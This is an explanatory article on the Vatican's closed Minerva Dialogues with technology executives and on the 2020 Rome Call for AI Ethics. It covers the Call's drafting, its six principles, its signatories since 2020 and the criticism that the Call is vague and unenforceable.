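# The Minerva Dialogues and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

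## What are the Minerva Dialogues, and who takes part?

The Minerva Dialogues, which began in 2016, are closed annual meetings in Rome where Catholic officials and thinkers discuss artificial intelligence with senior people from the technology industry. The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a public pledge of six principles, and its first signatories, including Microsoft and IBM, signed it on 28 February 2020. The Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education organises the Dialogues, while the Pontifical Academy for Life, another Vatican office, conceived the Call and promotes it.

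The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope, and "the Vatican" usually means the same thing. A dicastery is one of its departments, like a government ministry. A pontifical academy is a body of scholars that studies and advises but does not govern. The Academy for Life is the one for bioethics. Until 2022, the culture section of the Dicastery for Culture and Education was a separate office called the Pontifical Council for Culture, and older accounts of the Dialogues use that name.

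Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irish official who helps to organise the Dialogues, explained why two offices took up AI separately in a December 2021 interview with Green (2022), reported in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*. The Vatican, he said, is "not the most coordinated administrative unit". The Pontifical Academy of Sciences was holding conferences on AI, with Stephen Hawking present for some of the discussions. Vatican diplomats kept encountering the subject at UNESCO and the Council of Europe. The Academy for Life had widened its work from euthanasia, abortion and genetics to robotics and AI, and had joined with IBM and Microsoft on the Call. Tighe hoped that the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy office, would coordinate this work. By November 2026 the Holy See had a joint commission of its departments on AI, with Cardinal Michael Czerny as president, according to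 Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*.

### How the meetings began

The first meeting took place in 2016 in a private library in central Rome. The library belongs to the Dominicans, a Catholic religious order, and adjoins the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva, from which the Dialogues take their name. Silicon Valley executives met senior Catholic officials there, according to *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*, published by The Irish Times in May 2026. In 1633, in the same complex, Church inquisitors had forced Galileo to renounce his belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, told Wachtel (2026) for The Atlantic article *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church* that it felt odd to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

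Accounts differ on who approached whom. The Irish Times reports that Hoffman and other technology executives approached Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and asked how they could contact the Vatican. Tighe, who was at the first meeting in Rome, recalled that they wanted to alert the Church to something that was coming, and that the speed of development had surprised even them. The Atlantic instead reports that the Vatican invited the technologists and that Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep in California. Tighe had already remarked in passing in the 2021 interview that the people from the technology side "did the inviting initially".

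These three accounts are not independent. Tighe is the main interviewee in The Irish Times, so its version and the one he gave to Green may well rest on the same memory, although the newspaper does not attribute the conference story to him. The doorstep line in The Atlantic appears next to a quotation from Hoffman and probably comes from him, though Wachtel also spoke to Salobir. If so, each side remembers the other making the first approach, which is the more flattering version. The accounts are also compatible if a question at a conference was followed by a visit from Salobir and then a formal invitation from Rome. Tighe's account of the first step probably deserves more weight, because he gave it to Green more than four years before the two articles appeared and nothing in their conversation depended on it.

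Either way, Salobir was the intermediary. He founded Optic, a network that brings Catholic thinking to technology, and Green remembers talking to him as early as about 2014. Tighe credits him with being able to "walk in both worlds" with credibility. On the technology side, Hoffman has recruited other AI executives over the years. Tighe, a lawyer and moral theologian by training, had worked in the Vatican's communications office, where he helped to set up the papal Twitter account. He became the co-ordinator between Rome and Silicon Valley, mostly, he says, because English is his first language. Since 2022 he has been secretary, or second in command, of the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

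The executives wanted to involve religious traditions in general, The Irish Times reports, and Catholicism had a headquarters they could approach. Hoffman says he would accept a similar invitation from a council of important Buddhists, but none has come. The Dialogues did not begin as a project of Pope Francis, and Tighe treats the Vatican's interest as separate from the pope's. Francis became interested in the subject after European business leaders raised it with him, and in about 2018 he asked Tighe to develop the contacts.

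At first, no single Vatican department was responsible for the meetings. The early Vatican participants came from the office that then handled justice and peace, from communications and from the pontifical universities in Rome. By 2023, the Dicastery for Culture and Education was organising the meetings, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023).

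### What happens at a meeting

Meetings are based on shared readings. For the early sessions, the people from Silicon Valley picked articles they thought someone with no technical background could follow, and the group worked through them together. The purpose was educational, since most of the clergy had a lot to learn and Tighe holds that ethicists must understand an issue before they can speak on it. In late 2021, he described a format that was still more or less the same, though the texts had become more sophisticated.

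In the early years the technologists chose the reading, which gave them a large say in which questions came up. Tighe does not discuss this drawback, and he does not say whether the Church side later proposed texts of its own.

Formal discussion follows the articles and a set of fixed points. In Tighe's experience, much of the best talk happens outside the formal sessions, where people try out ideas "that maybe they would not take to the full table". He attributes this to the social side of the meetings and the habit of working together. He says the relationship matured enough over several years for each side to criticise the other's positions openly, which he considers an achievement in itself.

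The hardest part of the dialogues is translating between two ways of thinking about ethics. Technologists tend to approach a moral problem by asking about measurable consequences, while Catholic ethics also covers duties and values. Tighe thinks many scientists drift into consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, because it looks scientific, and he objects that it leaves out whatever nobody can measure. Salobir told The Atlantic that clergy and technologists come from "two different operating systems". The Vatican's academics found useful ideas in Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and in scholasticism, the medieval philosophy he worked in, and then had to put them into words an engineer could use.

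In one session that Tighe described to The Irish Times, presenters showed what AI could do for medical diagnosis and personalised treatment plans. Tighe accepted the benefits but thought that without fairer healthcare systems the tools would be "great for some" and would widen existing inequalities. He was asking who would benefit, while the presenters had focused on how large the benefit was. Hoffman remembers a Catholic participant interrupting a discussion of criminal sentencing with a similar question.

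Hoffman tells executives he wants to bring that the Catholics do not proselytise and often just ask questions. He calls himself a "mystical atheist" and values the Dialogues partly because Catholic teaching differs from the ideas current in Silicon Valley. Without that perspective, he says, technologists risk becoming "solipsistic and narcissistic". Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who has attended the Dialogues, told The Atlantic that some technology leaders have a more practical reason for taking part, which is that they treat the Church as a stand-in for what ordinary people worry about.

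### Who attends

No public list of participants exists. The Dialogues have no website and follow the Chatham House rule, according to Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* (2024). Under that rule, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. But when Pope Francis welcomed the participants in March 2023, he described them as scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers from technology, and officials, theologians and ethicists from the Church.

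Individual names come from journalists and from participants who have chosen to speak. On the technology side, besides Hoffman, both The Irish Times and The Atlantic name Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft. Religion News Service adds three more:

- James Manyika, a former head of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm
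- Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis
- Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, a former Google executive in Europe

The publicly named participants tend to be very senior, and several are known for posts they had already left. This may reflect who attends, or only whom reporters recognise. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Francis in private audiences, and Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) treats those visits as separate from the Dialogues.

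The most recent meeting that a named participant has reported attending was in October 2025. Anne Bouverot, then France's special envoy for AI, wrote in *The Vatican's Voice of Reason on AI* (Bouverot, 2025), an article for the commentary service Project Syndicate, that she had just returned from taking part in the Minerva Dialogues in Rome. The circle has therefore widened at some point beyond clergy, scholars and company people to include at least one government representative. She wrote warmly about the Vatican's approach but, as the rule requires, did not disclose who else was present or what they said.

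A second account from the same autumn may describe the Dialogues. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport retells a newsletter in which Sullivan described a closed Vatican meeting on AI ethics, attended by religious thinkers, academics and leading members of the industry. At an optional morning Mass, a technology executive who was not Catholic told her that he had come to keep in touch with what people have always cared about. The season and guest list fit the Dialogues, and Sullivan has taken part in them. But Newport does not name the event, and the Vatican held at least one other conference on AI in 2025, so the link is a plausible guess. No participant appears to have publicly described a meeting in 2026.

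### What the meetings produce

The Dialogues end without a signed text or any commitments from the participants. When Green asked Tighe whether the conversations had led to action, Tighe replied that he was not sure anything had "turned into direct actions", since the Church was not really an actor in the field. He did point to mutual respect, and to a readiness on the Vatican's side to believe that AI developers mostly have good intentions alongside their commercial aims.

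The clearest product of the Minerva Dialogues is a public conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", which the Pontifical Council for Culture and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development held in September 2019. Tighe called it a fruit of the closed meetings, because the trust built there allowed the Vatican to bring people such as Hoffman and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, into an open event. Lyman (2019) reported from the conference, which took place in a Jesuit meeting hall with clergy in the audience. Hoffman said there that he looks for businesses that appeal to at least one of the seven deadly sins, and he assigned greed to LinkedIn. Tighe took the joke seriously and thought it showed how predictable human selfishness is and how easily a business can bet on it. Green notes that by 2021 Hoffman had revised his position to stress that companies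 must also actively limit the impulse to vice, but does not say whether priests influenced the change.

The meetings also changed how the Vatican looked for expertise. As the meetings continued, Tighe concluded that a handful of officials in Rome could not supply enough expertise, and the Council for Culture set up a Centre for Digital Culture to draw on scholars at Catholic universities around the world. Meanwhile, Salobir spent more time inside companies.

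Religion News Service traces the AI company Anthropic's Catholic contacts to an email of October 2025 that introduced Chris Olah, one of its founders, to an American theologian, Charles Camosy, who then brought in Green. These contacts came through American universities and parishes, and there is little evidence that the Dialogues led to them. The only visible link to Rome is Tighe. In January 2026 Anthropic listed him among the outside commenters on its new "constitution", the document that sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have, along with Green and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley.

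Tighe, who was present, said the Dialogues were the first thing that raised AI with Vatican people "in a serious way". The Irish Times goes further and connects the 2016 meeting in the library to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a major teaching letter published in May 2026. It is harder to accept that one led to the other, because by Tighe's own account the Vatican was hearing about AI from several sources at once.

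### The objection to closed doors

Meetings like these may do more for the companies than for anyone else. The Atlantic says that talking to the Church could help technology leaders repair a poor reputation by signalling that they take ethics seriously. The Church also has reason to be flattered by the attention, since scandal and secularism have eroded its moral authority. Some Catholics have refused to work with the industry at all. The charge that companies use the Church to improve their image acquired a name, "pope washing", in May 2026, when Religion News Service reported unease over Olah's place on the platform at the launch of the encyclical. That complaint was about Anthropic and a very public event, so it does not fully apply to the Dialogues.

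A company gets little credit from a meeting it does not mention, and neither Schmidt nor Scott has said much about attending. Religion News Service presents the Chatham House rule as protection for people who do not want their companies tied to the Catholic brand, which is nearly the opposite of seeking a better reputation. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check what participants say or find out whether any product or policy changed afterwards. Participants can disclose their attendance when it suits them and choose which stories to tell.

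Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago and an adviser to the pope, conceded to The Atlantic that there is a "possibility" that the collaboration could go wrong and that companies could manipulate it. He still thinks the Church should "stay in the game", get to know people and try to persuade them. The Church's part, in his words, is to propose and not to impose. This approach depends on persuasion working, and the record there is mixed. Green recalls developing ethics materials with Google and other companies around 2018, and those efforts did not always seem to make a difference.

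Salobir replies more bluntly that trying to stop AI is like trying to stop the rain: "You can disagree with the rain, but you will still be wet." That may answer someone who wants the Church to oppose the technology outright, but it doesn't answer a critic who wants the Church to engage with the same executives in public. The comparison also understates the guests' responsibility, because nobody controls the rain, while the guests decide much of what their companies build. Salobir has an interest in the matter too. TechCentral.ie reports that the Human Technology Foundation, which he heads, counts Qualcomm and the data-analysis company Palantir among its members. Membership of a separate foundation is not evidence that either company shapes the Dialogues, but it makes openness about them more desirable.

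It is unclear whether access to the industry softens the Church's criticism of it. The Atlantic suggests that a Church too hard on AI could put the relationship at risk. In Tighe's experience, familiarity has made the exchanges franker. Only the participants can judge what happens in private, but Pope Leo has criticised the industry in public. He has complained of a "handful of companies" with "oligopolistic control" over a technology that can influence behaviour and rewrite history.

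## What does the Rome Call ask of those who sign it?

The Rome Call is a signed public document of a few pages, whereas the Minerva Dialogues leave no written record. Its signatories express a wish to promote six principles for the ethical use of AI. The language is earnest and the word "must" appears often, but the text rarely specifies who must do what. The way it was written helps explain this.

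### How the text came about

Pope John Paul II founded the Pontifical Academy for Life in 1994, at the suggestion of the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune. In a letter for its 25th anniversary, Pope Francis encouraged the Academy's move beyond bioethics and urged it to take up new technologies. Academy officials presented the letter at a press conference (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father*, 2019). The Academy devoted its February 2019 assembly to robotics and the next year's to AI. In his address to the robotics assembly, Francis said he wanted believers to help find "operational criteria that can be universally shared" (*Robo Ethics, address of Pope Francis*, 2019), which is close to the task the Call took on.

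People in the industry had approached the Academy too. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, said at the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) that "those directly concerned" had invited it to deal with AI. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and former engineer who teaches the ethics of technology in Rome, has described one such approach. He was talking about algorithms and ethics at the Italian embassy to the Holy See when Pier Luigi Dal Pino of Microsoft told him that his views were close to the company's. Benanti told this story on the podcast of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Smith, in *Father Paolo Benanti*), where neither man had much reason to bring up awkward details. Benanti took his interest and his contacts to Paglia, who had been his parish priest when he was a boy.

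Smith visited the Vatican on 13 February 2019. He met Paglia first and then the pope, and Benanti showed the delegation round the Vatican Library, according to Aleteia's *Pope Francis and president of Microsoft discuss AI* (2019). Smith and Paglia told Francis that they would sponsor a 6,000-euro prize for a doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. America Magazine (2019) reported that Smith also said he would attend the Academy's 2020 assembly.

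It is less clear who drafted the Call. Benanti remembers starting work on it with Microsoft "and other people". Paglia (2020), in *2020 General Assembly of the Pontifical Academy For Life Opening Address*, credited leading experts and some of the Academy's members, and said that the Academy had not sought any money from Microsoft or IBM. McCormick (2020), in *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had hosted the Academy's representatives and given feedback on the document during drafting. Microsoft therefore had input into a pledge it later signed, though none of these accounts traces a particular phrase to the company.

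The Academy submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval, and to the other dicasteries that deal with its subjects. Paglia still said the Call was "not an official text of the Academy", only something the Academy had proposed and he endorsed.

The signing took place on 28 February 2020 in an auditorium on the Via della Conciliazione, the avenue that leads to St Peter's. The press release, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), names one person for each of the five bodies:

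- Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president, for the Pontifical Academy for Life
- Brad Smith, president, for Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president, for IBM
- Qu Dongyu, director-general, for the FAO
- Paola Pisano, minister for innovation, for the Italian government

David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended and supported the Call but did not sign it. Two days earlier, Paglia had told the Academy to expect signatures from Smith, Kelly and Qu and had not mentioned Pisano, so the Italian government was probably a late addition. Francis was ill, so Paglia read out his speech for him. The Call's website lists the press release under February 2022, which is the wrong year for the signing, but its home page gives the correct one.

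### Three conditions and three sections

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has an introduction followed by sections on ethics, education and rights. The ethics section starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and sets three conditions for technology to count as true progress. It must include every human being and discriminate against no one. It must have the good of humankind, and of each person, at its heart. It must also care for the planet, which includes using AI for sustainable food systems. The section also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and it forbids using AI to exploit others.

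The education section is harder for a company to act on. It calls for courses that join the humanities to science and technology, lifelong learning for elderly people, and offline services for them while other services move online. It also says that AI should help disabled people learn and live more independently, and that an overhaul of school curricula is "essential". The text does not assign these tasks to anyone, and of the first five signatories, only the Italian government ran a national school system.

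The rights section deals with law and uses softer verbs. It calls legal regulation indispensable "in some cases" and says it is essential "to consider" some form of a "duty of explanation", which would let people learn the logic behind an automated decision and the system's purpose. It also says new forms of regulation "must be encouraged", especially for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights. Facial recognition is the only example. The text does not ban it or limit who may use it, and gives no test for deciding what else counts as high-risk. The text does not mention weapons, although it expresses a hope that AI will help to keep international peace.

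Jay Richards, a Catholic writer and a fellow of the Discovery Institute, was uneasy that IBM and Microsoft were endorsing new regulation alongside the Church. In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?*, he warned of regulatory capture, in which large firms help to write rules that keep smaller competitors out. That does happen, but the Call contains no specific rule that could favour anyone. A company could cite the same sentence of it when lobbying for either a strict law or a weak one.

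### Algorethics

The text defines algorethics both as "ethics by design" from the start of an algorithm's development and as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. Pegoraro and Curzel (2023), in *Rome call for AI Ethics*, cite a 2018 book by Benanti for the word and present algorethics as giving developers direction rather than restraining them.

Benanti means it literally. A machine that decides who gets a loan compares numbers, such as the chance of repayment. In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he argued that a machine that can grant or refuse something so important must also take in human values, so someone has to put those values into a form it can compute. Before the signing, he had told reporters that programmers need a way to express good and bad through the numbers an algorithm works on.

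In his speech at the signing, Paglia (2020, *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life. Call to Commitment*) argued that ethical principles are "almost useless" once a product is finished, and that companies should consider ethics as early as when they choose which projects to fund. Francis (2020, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*), in a speech that Paglia read out, also wanted outside scrutiny. He described algorethics as a way to secure a "competent and shared review" of how technology enters human relationships. He warned that trusting developers' moral sense is not enough, and wanted new social bodies to represent users and educators.

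The Call's "ethics by design" is closest to what Paglia described, and the text does not provide for the bodies that Francis wanted. Benanti had himself identified a difficulty with his programme at the same press conference, when he said that turning human problems into statistics and equations creates the illusion that computers can solve them. This seems to apply to moral problems too. Five years later, *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on systems that recommend content to users, still found it a significant challenge to turn the Call's principles into design methods.

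### The six principles

The principles come at the end of the text and get one sentence each.

Transparency means that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. The phrase could mean that explainability is a matter of principle, as Pegoraro and Curzel restate it, or that a system only has to be explainable in theory. The requirement falls on systems, so no particular person has to do the explaining, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to someone who has just been denied a loan. Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, told McCormick that "your notion of transparency and my notion of transparency might be very different". *The call*, on the Rome Call website, uses the stronger phrase "understandable to all". Benanti had acknowledged that people understand the most efficient algorithms least, but the Call gives no guidance on how much accuracy to give up for a clearer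 explanation.

Inclusion requires attention to the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit from AI and have the best possible conditions to develop. The text does not specify who is responsible for this, or distinguish between considering people's needs, which a design team can do, and ensuring that everyone benefits, which would require affordable access and probably public money. Kelly came closer to addressing the second task when he said in his speech that AI must not go "only to the haves", as Crux's *Tech heads join Vatican in clarion call for a new generation* (2020) reported.

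Only the responsibility principle specifies who must follow it, namely those who design AI and those who deploy it. They must proceed "with responsibility and transparency", which is nearly circular. The principle does not mention investors or suppliers of data.

Later accounts often call this principle "accountability", including those on the Call's own website, by Pegoraro and Curzel, and in Catholic News Agency's report on the signing by Cisco, the network equipment maker. The difference matters in English because a person can work responsibly without having to answer to anyone for the result. The website adds that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does", an obligation that the signed sentence does not contain. The change may just come from translation, since the Italian word *responsabilità* covers both meanings, but a reader who knows only the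 later wording will think that the first signatories accepted more than they did.

The principle of impartiality, "do not create or act according to bias", is a command with no stated subject. McCormick took it to apply to the people who build the systems, while the website applies it to the systems themselves. The ethics section partly clarifies the principle by quoting the Universal Declaration's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination, which includes race, sex, language and religion. But the Call doesn't define bias. A bank that applies one credit standard to everyone may approve very different shares of two groups, and a bank that evens out the shares may have to use different standards. Without a definition, both banks could call their systems impartial.

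On reliability, the Rome Call requires only that AI systems be able to work reliably. It sets no error rate or test, and does not distinguish between recommending a film and diagnosing a tumour. Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering who spoke alongside Paglia and Benanti before the signing, was more specific about medicine. She said that the reliability of AI varies from one medical field to another, and that systems therefore need different forms of validation.

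Security and privacy, the sixth principle, requires systems to work securely and to respect the privacy of "users". That word is narrow because it excludes people who don't use the system, such as a passerby whose face is scanned by a street camera. The text does not mention consent to data collection or limits on how long a company may keep the data. Francis was sharper in his speech the same day, complaining that algorithms extract data to control people's habits "for commercial or political ends, frequently without our knowledge".

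### What a signature commits to

Taken literally, the Rome Call commits its signatories to very little. In the sentence that introduces the principles, they "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. The wording on the website is firmer, and signatories there "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. Paglia likewise told the Academy that signatories commit to the principles in designing, developing and using their systems. According to the website, signatories also committed to request AI whose sole goal is not greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers. The signed text never mentions profit, and on replacement it offers only a general vision of technology that supports human beings and does not gradually replace them.

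The text sets no deadlines, reporting duties or sanctions. It appoints no one to check on signatories or hear complaints, and it has no procedure for removing a company that ignores it. Paglia said that signing would bring costs for companies, but the document does not require them to spend a particular sum or withdraw a particular product. He told the Academy that the Call would become "truly effective" to the extent that more companies, agencies, governments and regulators signed.

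### Why "Rome" and not "Vatican"

The Rome Call depends on having many signatories, so it has to be easy to sign. Benanti told Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that the promoters wanted a non-denominational text that could be "minimally acceptable to everyone", so they named it after the city rather than the Vatican. They also held the ceremony just outside the Vatican, on Italian soil, though Benanti said that was for practical reasons.

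The wording fits his account. The text quotes the Universal Declaration as its authority and does not mention God or the Church. Francis, in his speech, called human rights a point of convergence between different worldviews. He also listed the principles of Catholic social teaching that he hoped algorethics would bring to technology: dignity, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity. The Call leaves out subsidiarity, the idea that decisions belong at the lowest level that can properly take them, which is a pity because the principle bears directly on a technology that a few companies control.

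Leaving Catholic doctrine out of the Rome Call still helped it attract signatories. A UN agency could hardly have signed a statement of Catholic doctrine, and neither could the Jewish, Muslim and Asian religious leaders who signed in later years. The omission also helped Microsoft. *Papal adviser, head of Microsoft talk ethics and AI in conversation* (McClenahan, 2024) reports that Smith has had to answer people who disagree with Church teaching or think a tie to one religion is too narrow. Answering them is easier when the shared text contains no doctrine.

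Richards complained that the Call offers no fresh Catholic insight and mostly restates the obvious. He is largely right about the six principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already mapped the existing guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what those words meant and how to put them into practice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 such initiatives and warned that agreement at this level can hide deep political and moral disagreement. He compared AI with medicine, which has similar principles but also professional duties, proven ways of putting principles into practice and legal accountability. The Call came late to this literature and did nothing to fill those gaps. The Call's concern for the planet was less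 common, and Smith singled it out on his podcast as something most sets of AI principles lack.

The Call's supporters do not claim that it is precise. Smith said that no single document can answer every question about implementation, and Benanti described it to Tews as a cultural movement that is much harder to put into practice. Cory Labrecque, a member of the Academy who was in the auditorium, wrote in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that the next task was to "elucidate and elaborate" the principles, especially where they get in the way of innovation and productivity.

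The Rome Call gave a Church body, a UN agency, a government and two technology companies a common vocabulary, which was probably as much as they could have agreed on in 2020. Its breadth is most limiting when signatories disagree about a particular use of AI, because the text cannot settle the argument. One signatory could sell facial recognition to the police and another could refuse to, and both could truthfully say that they favour new regulation, oppose bias and respect their users' privacy.

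## Who has signed since 2020, and what has signing changed?

Three large technology companies have signed the Rome Call since its launch: Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce. Universities and religious leaders have joined in larger numbers. The main signings after 2020 were these:

| Date | Who signed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Eight universities, at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana |
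| 10 January 2023 | A rabbi from Israel's Chief Rabbinate and a Muslim leader from Abu Dhabi |
| 24 April 2024 | Cisco |
| 30 April 2024 | The Archbishop of Canterbury, for the Church of England |
| 10 July 2024 | Sixteen religious leaders, in Hiroshima |
| 13 June 2025 | Qualcomm |
| 27 October 2025 | Salesforce |
| January 2026 (date listed) | The Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya |

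### Universities and religions

IBM led and Notre Dame hosted the summit on the Call where the universities signed. IBM (2024) counts 40 educational institutions at the event. Only eight universities signed, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, including Notre Dame and the universities of Florida, Johannesburg and Navarra. The others did not necessarily refuse, since a university may need months to approve a public pledge.

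In January 2023 the Call became an interreligious project. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics* (2023) announced that two new signatories would come to the Vatican: Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023) lists bin Bayyah's forum and the rabbinate's interfaith commission as promoters of the event. The organisers issued a joint declaration.

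Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Rome Call at the Academy's headquarters in April 2024 (RenAIssance Foundation, 2024). He said the advances AI offers cannot be "the sole property of its developers".

The largest signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, the second day of a two-day meeting. The Academy and its Israeli and Emirati partners organised the meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, and they chose the city because of what destructive technology had done there. The programme in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists first-day sessions on the science of AI, its practical uses and its governance, with executives from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco speaking in the session on practical uses. The second day's programme began with an atomic bomb survivor's testimony and a wreath-laying. Sixteen new signatories then signed in the Peace Memorial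 Park. The organisers counted eleven world religions at the event, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith.

Paolo Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI that the organisers had said would become an integral part of the Call. According to the Holy See Press Office's summary, the addendum treats the ethical governance of this technology as a continuing process that needs sustained commitment from everyone involved. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and the Church of England had all signed the Call before the addendum was presented, and it is unclear from the announcements whether it binds them, though IBM said in Hiroshima that it was renewing its commitment. The organisers also issued a Hiroshima Appeal calling for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. The Israeli and Emirati partners were still working together even though the war in Gaza was in its tenth month.

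In describing the event, the Holy See Press Office made the much bigger claim that the Call's platform is "representative of most people on the planet", citing a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religion. That does not follow, because few religions have anyone who can sign for all their members. Welby signed only for the Church of England, and believers who have never heard of the Call have not agreed to it.

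### The companies, and the ones that are missing

The Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024) reported that Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed in Rome after an audience with Pope Francis. Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, and Sabastian Niles, the president and chief legal officer of Salesforce, signed at the Academy in 2025. Cisco builds networks, Qualcomm designs chips and Salesforce sells business software, so none is known mainly for developing the largest AI models.

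OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not among the signatories that the Call's promoters have announced. Fortune (2020) described Facebook (now Meta), Google and Amazon as "notably absent" at the launch. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) listed the earlier technology leaders as Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm, and by December 2026 the Rome Call home page had reported no new company after Salesforce. The promoters hold a ceremony for each big company that joins, so they would probably have announced it if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta had signed.

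It is not public whether the four declined or the Academy never asked them. On its *Join Us* page, the RenAIssance Foundation seeks organisations large and credible enough to speed up AI ethics, which describes all four. It also requires candidates to have done nothing incompatible with the Call's principles, but does not specify who decides this.

The promoters' press releases give no running total and refer to "countless" or "numerous" universities. There are at least 40 signatories, counting the first five, those in the table and three smaller bodies that the RenAIssance Foundation listed in late 2025. Those three are GEDAI, the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute and the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, a Catholic girls' school. Nearly half of the 40 are individual religious leaders signing for their communities. Eight are universities, five are large technology companies, and one is a national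 government, Italy's.

Endorsers are a separate and much smaller group of private individuals. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* page lists 20 of them, about half academics, with a few doctors and people from business. One is Jimena Viveros Alvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, who was also on the Hiroshima programme. Endorsers do not commit their employers, so the listing of Jeff Kavanaugh of the Infosys Knowledge Institute does not make the technology company Infosys a signatory.

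### The RenAIssance Foundation

Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021, at Paglia's proposal, to spread the Call. It has "public canonical juridical personality", meaning it is a legal person under Church law and acts in the Church's name. The foundation describes itself as an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, so it exists to carry out the Academy's work. Its office is at the Academy, and it is on Vatican City State's register of non-profit organisations.

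The two bodies also share a president. Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's chancellor since 2011, succeeded Paglia as its president in May 2025, after Paglia reached the retirement age of 80 (Wooden, 2025). By October he was president of the Foundation too. Benanti is the Foundation's scientific director, and Andrea Ciucci, a priest, is its secretary general. Pegoraro and Elisabetta Curzel, who handles the Foundation's communications, wrote the 2023 article on the Call, so it is an insiders' account.

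Besides recruiting signatories, the Foundation promotes research and works with universities, companies and governments. Its most substantial recent agreement is with the UN-mandated University for Peace. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), the agreement runs for three years from 1 February 2026, and Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March. It covers postgraduate teaching, conferences, staff and student exchanges, and joint publications, but leaves each programme to a later addendum. Ciucci also announced a master's degree on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between religions. In November 2026 the Academy signed a separate memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace.

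Very little is public about the Foundation's finances. Fundraising is one of its stated purposes, and its web page gives bank details for donations but no budget, accounts or donor names. The page for prospective signatories does not mention a fee. Paglia said in 2020 that the Academy had not sought money from Microsoft or IBM, but that was more than a year before the Foundation existed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any signatory helps to fund it. The Foundation ought to publish its donors, because it screens companies and then publicises their good intentions.

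### What signatories have done differently

The Foundation's *Join Us* page requires signatories to make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, promote them to partners and report on what they have done. The reporting requirement goes beyond the signed text, but the page does not specify how often or to whom signatories must report, or what happens if they never do. It provides for no audit, penalty or way to remove a signatory, and the Call's news pages do not mention any removal.

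Signing the Call had an effect only if it led an organisation to do something it would not have done otherwise. The companies' own statements mostly suggest that it did not. IBM introduced its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018, two years before the Call, according to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*. The same article describes an internal ethics board, tools for governing AI and the release of open-source models, but does not attribute any of them to the Call.

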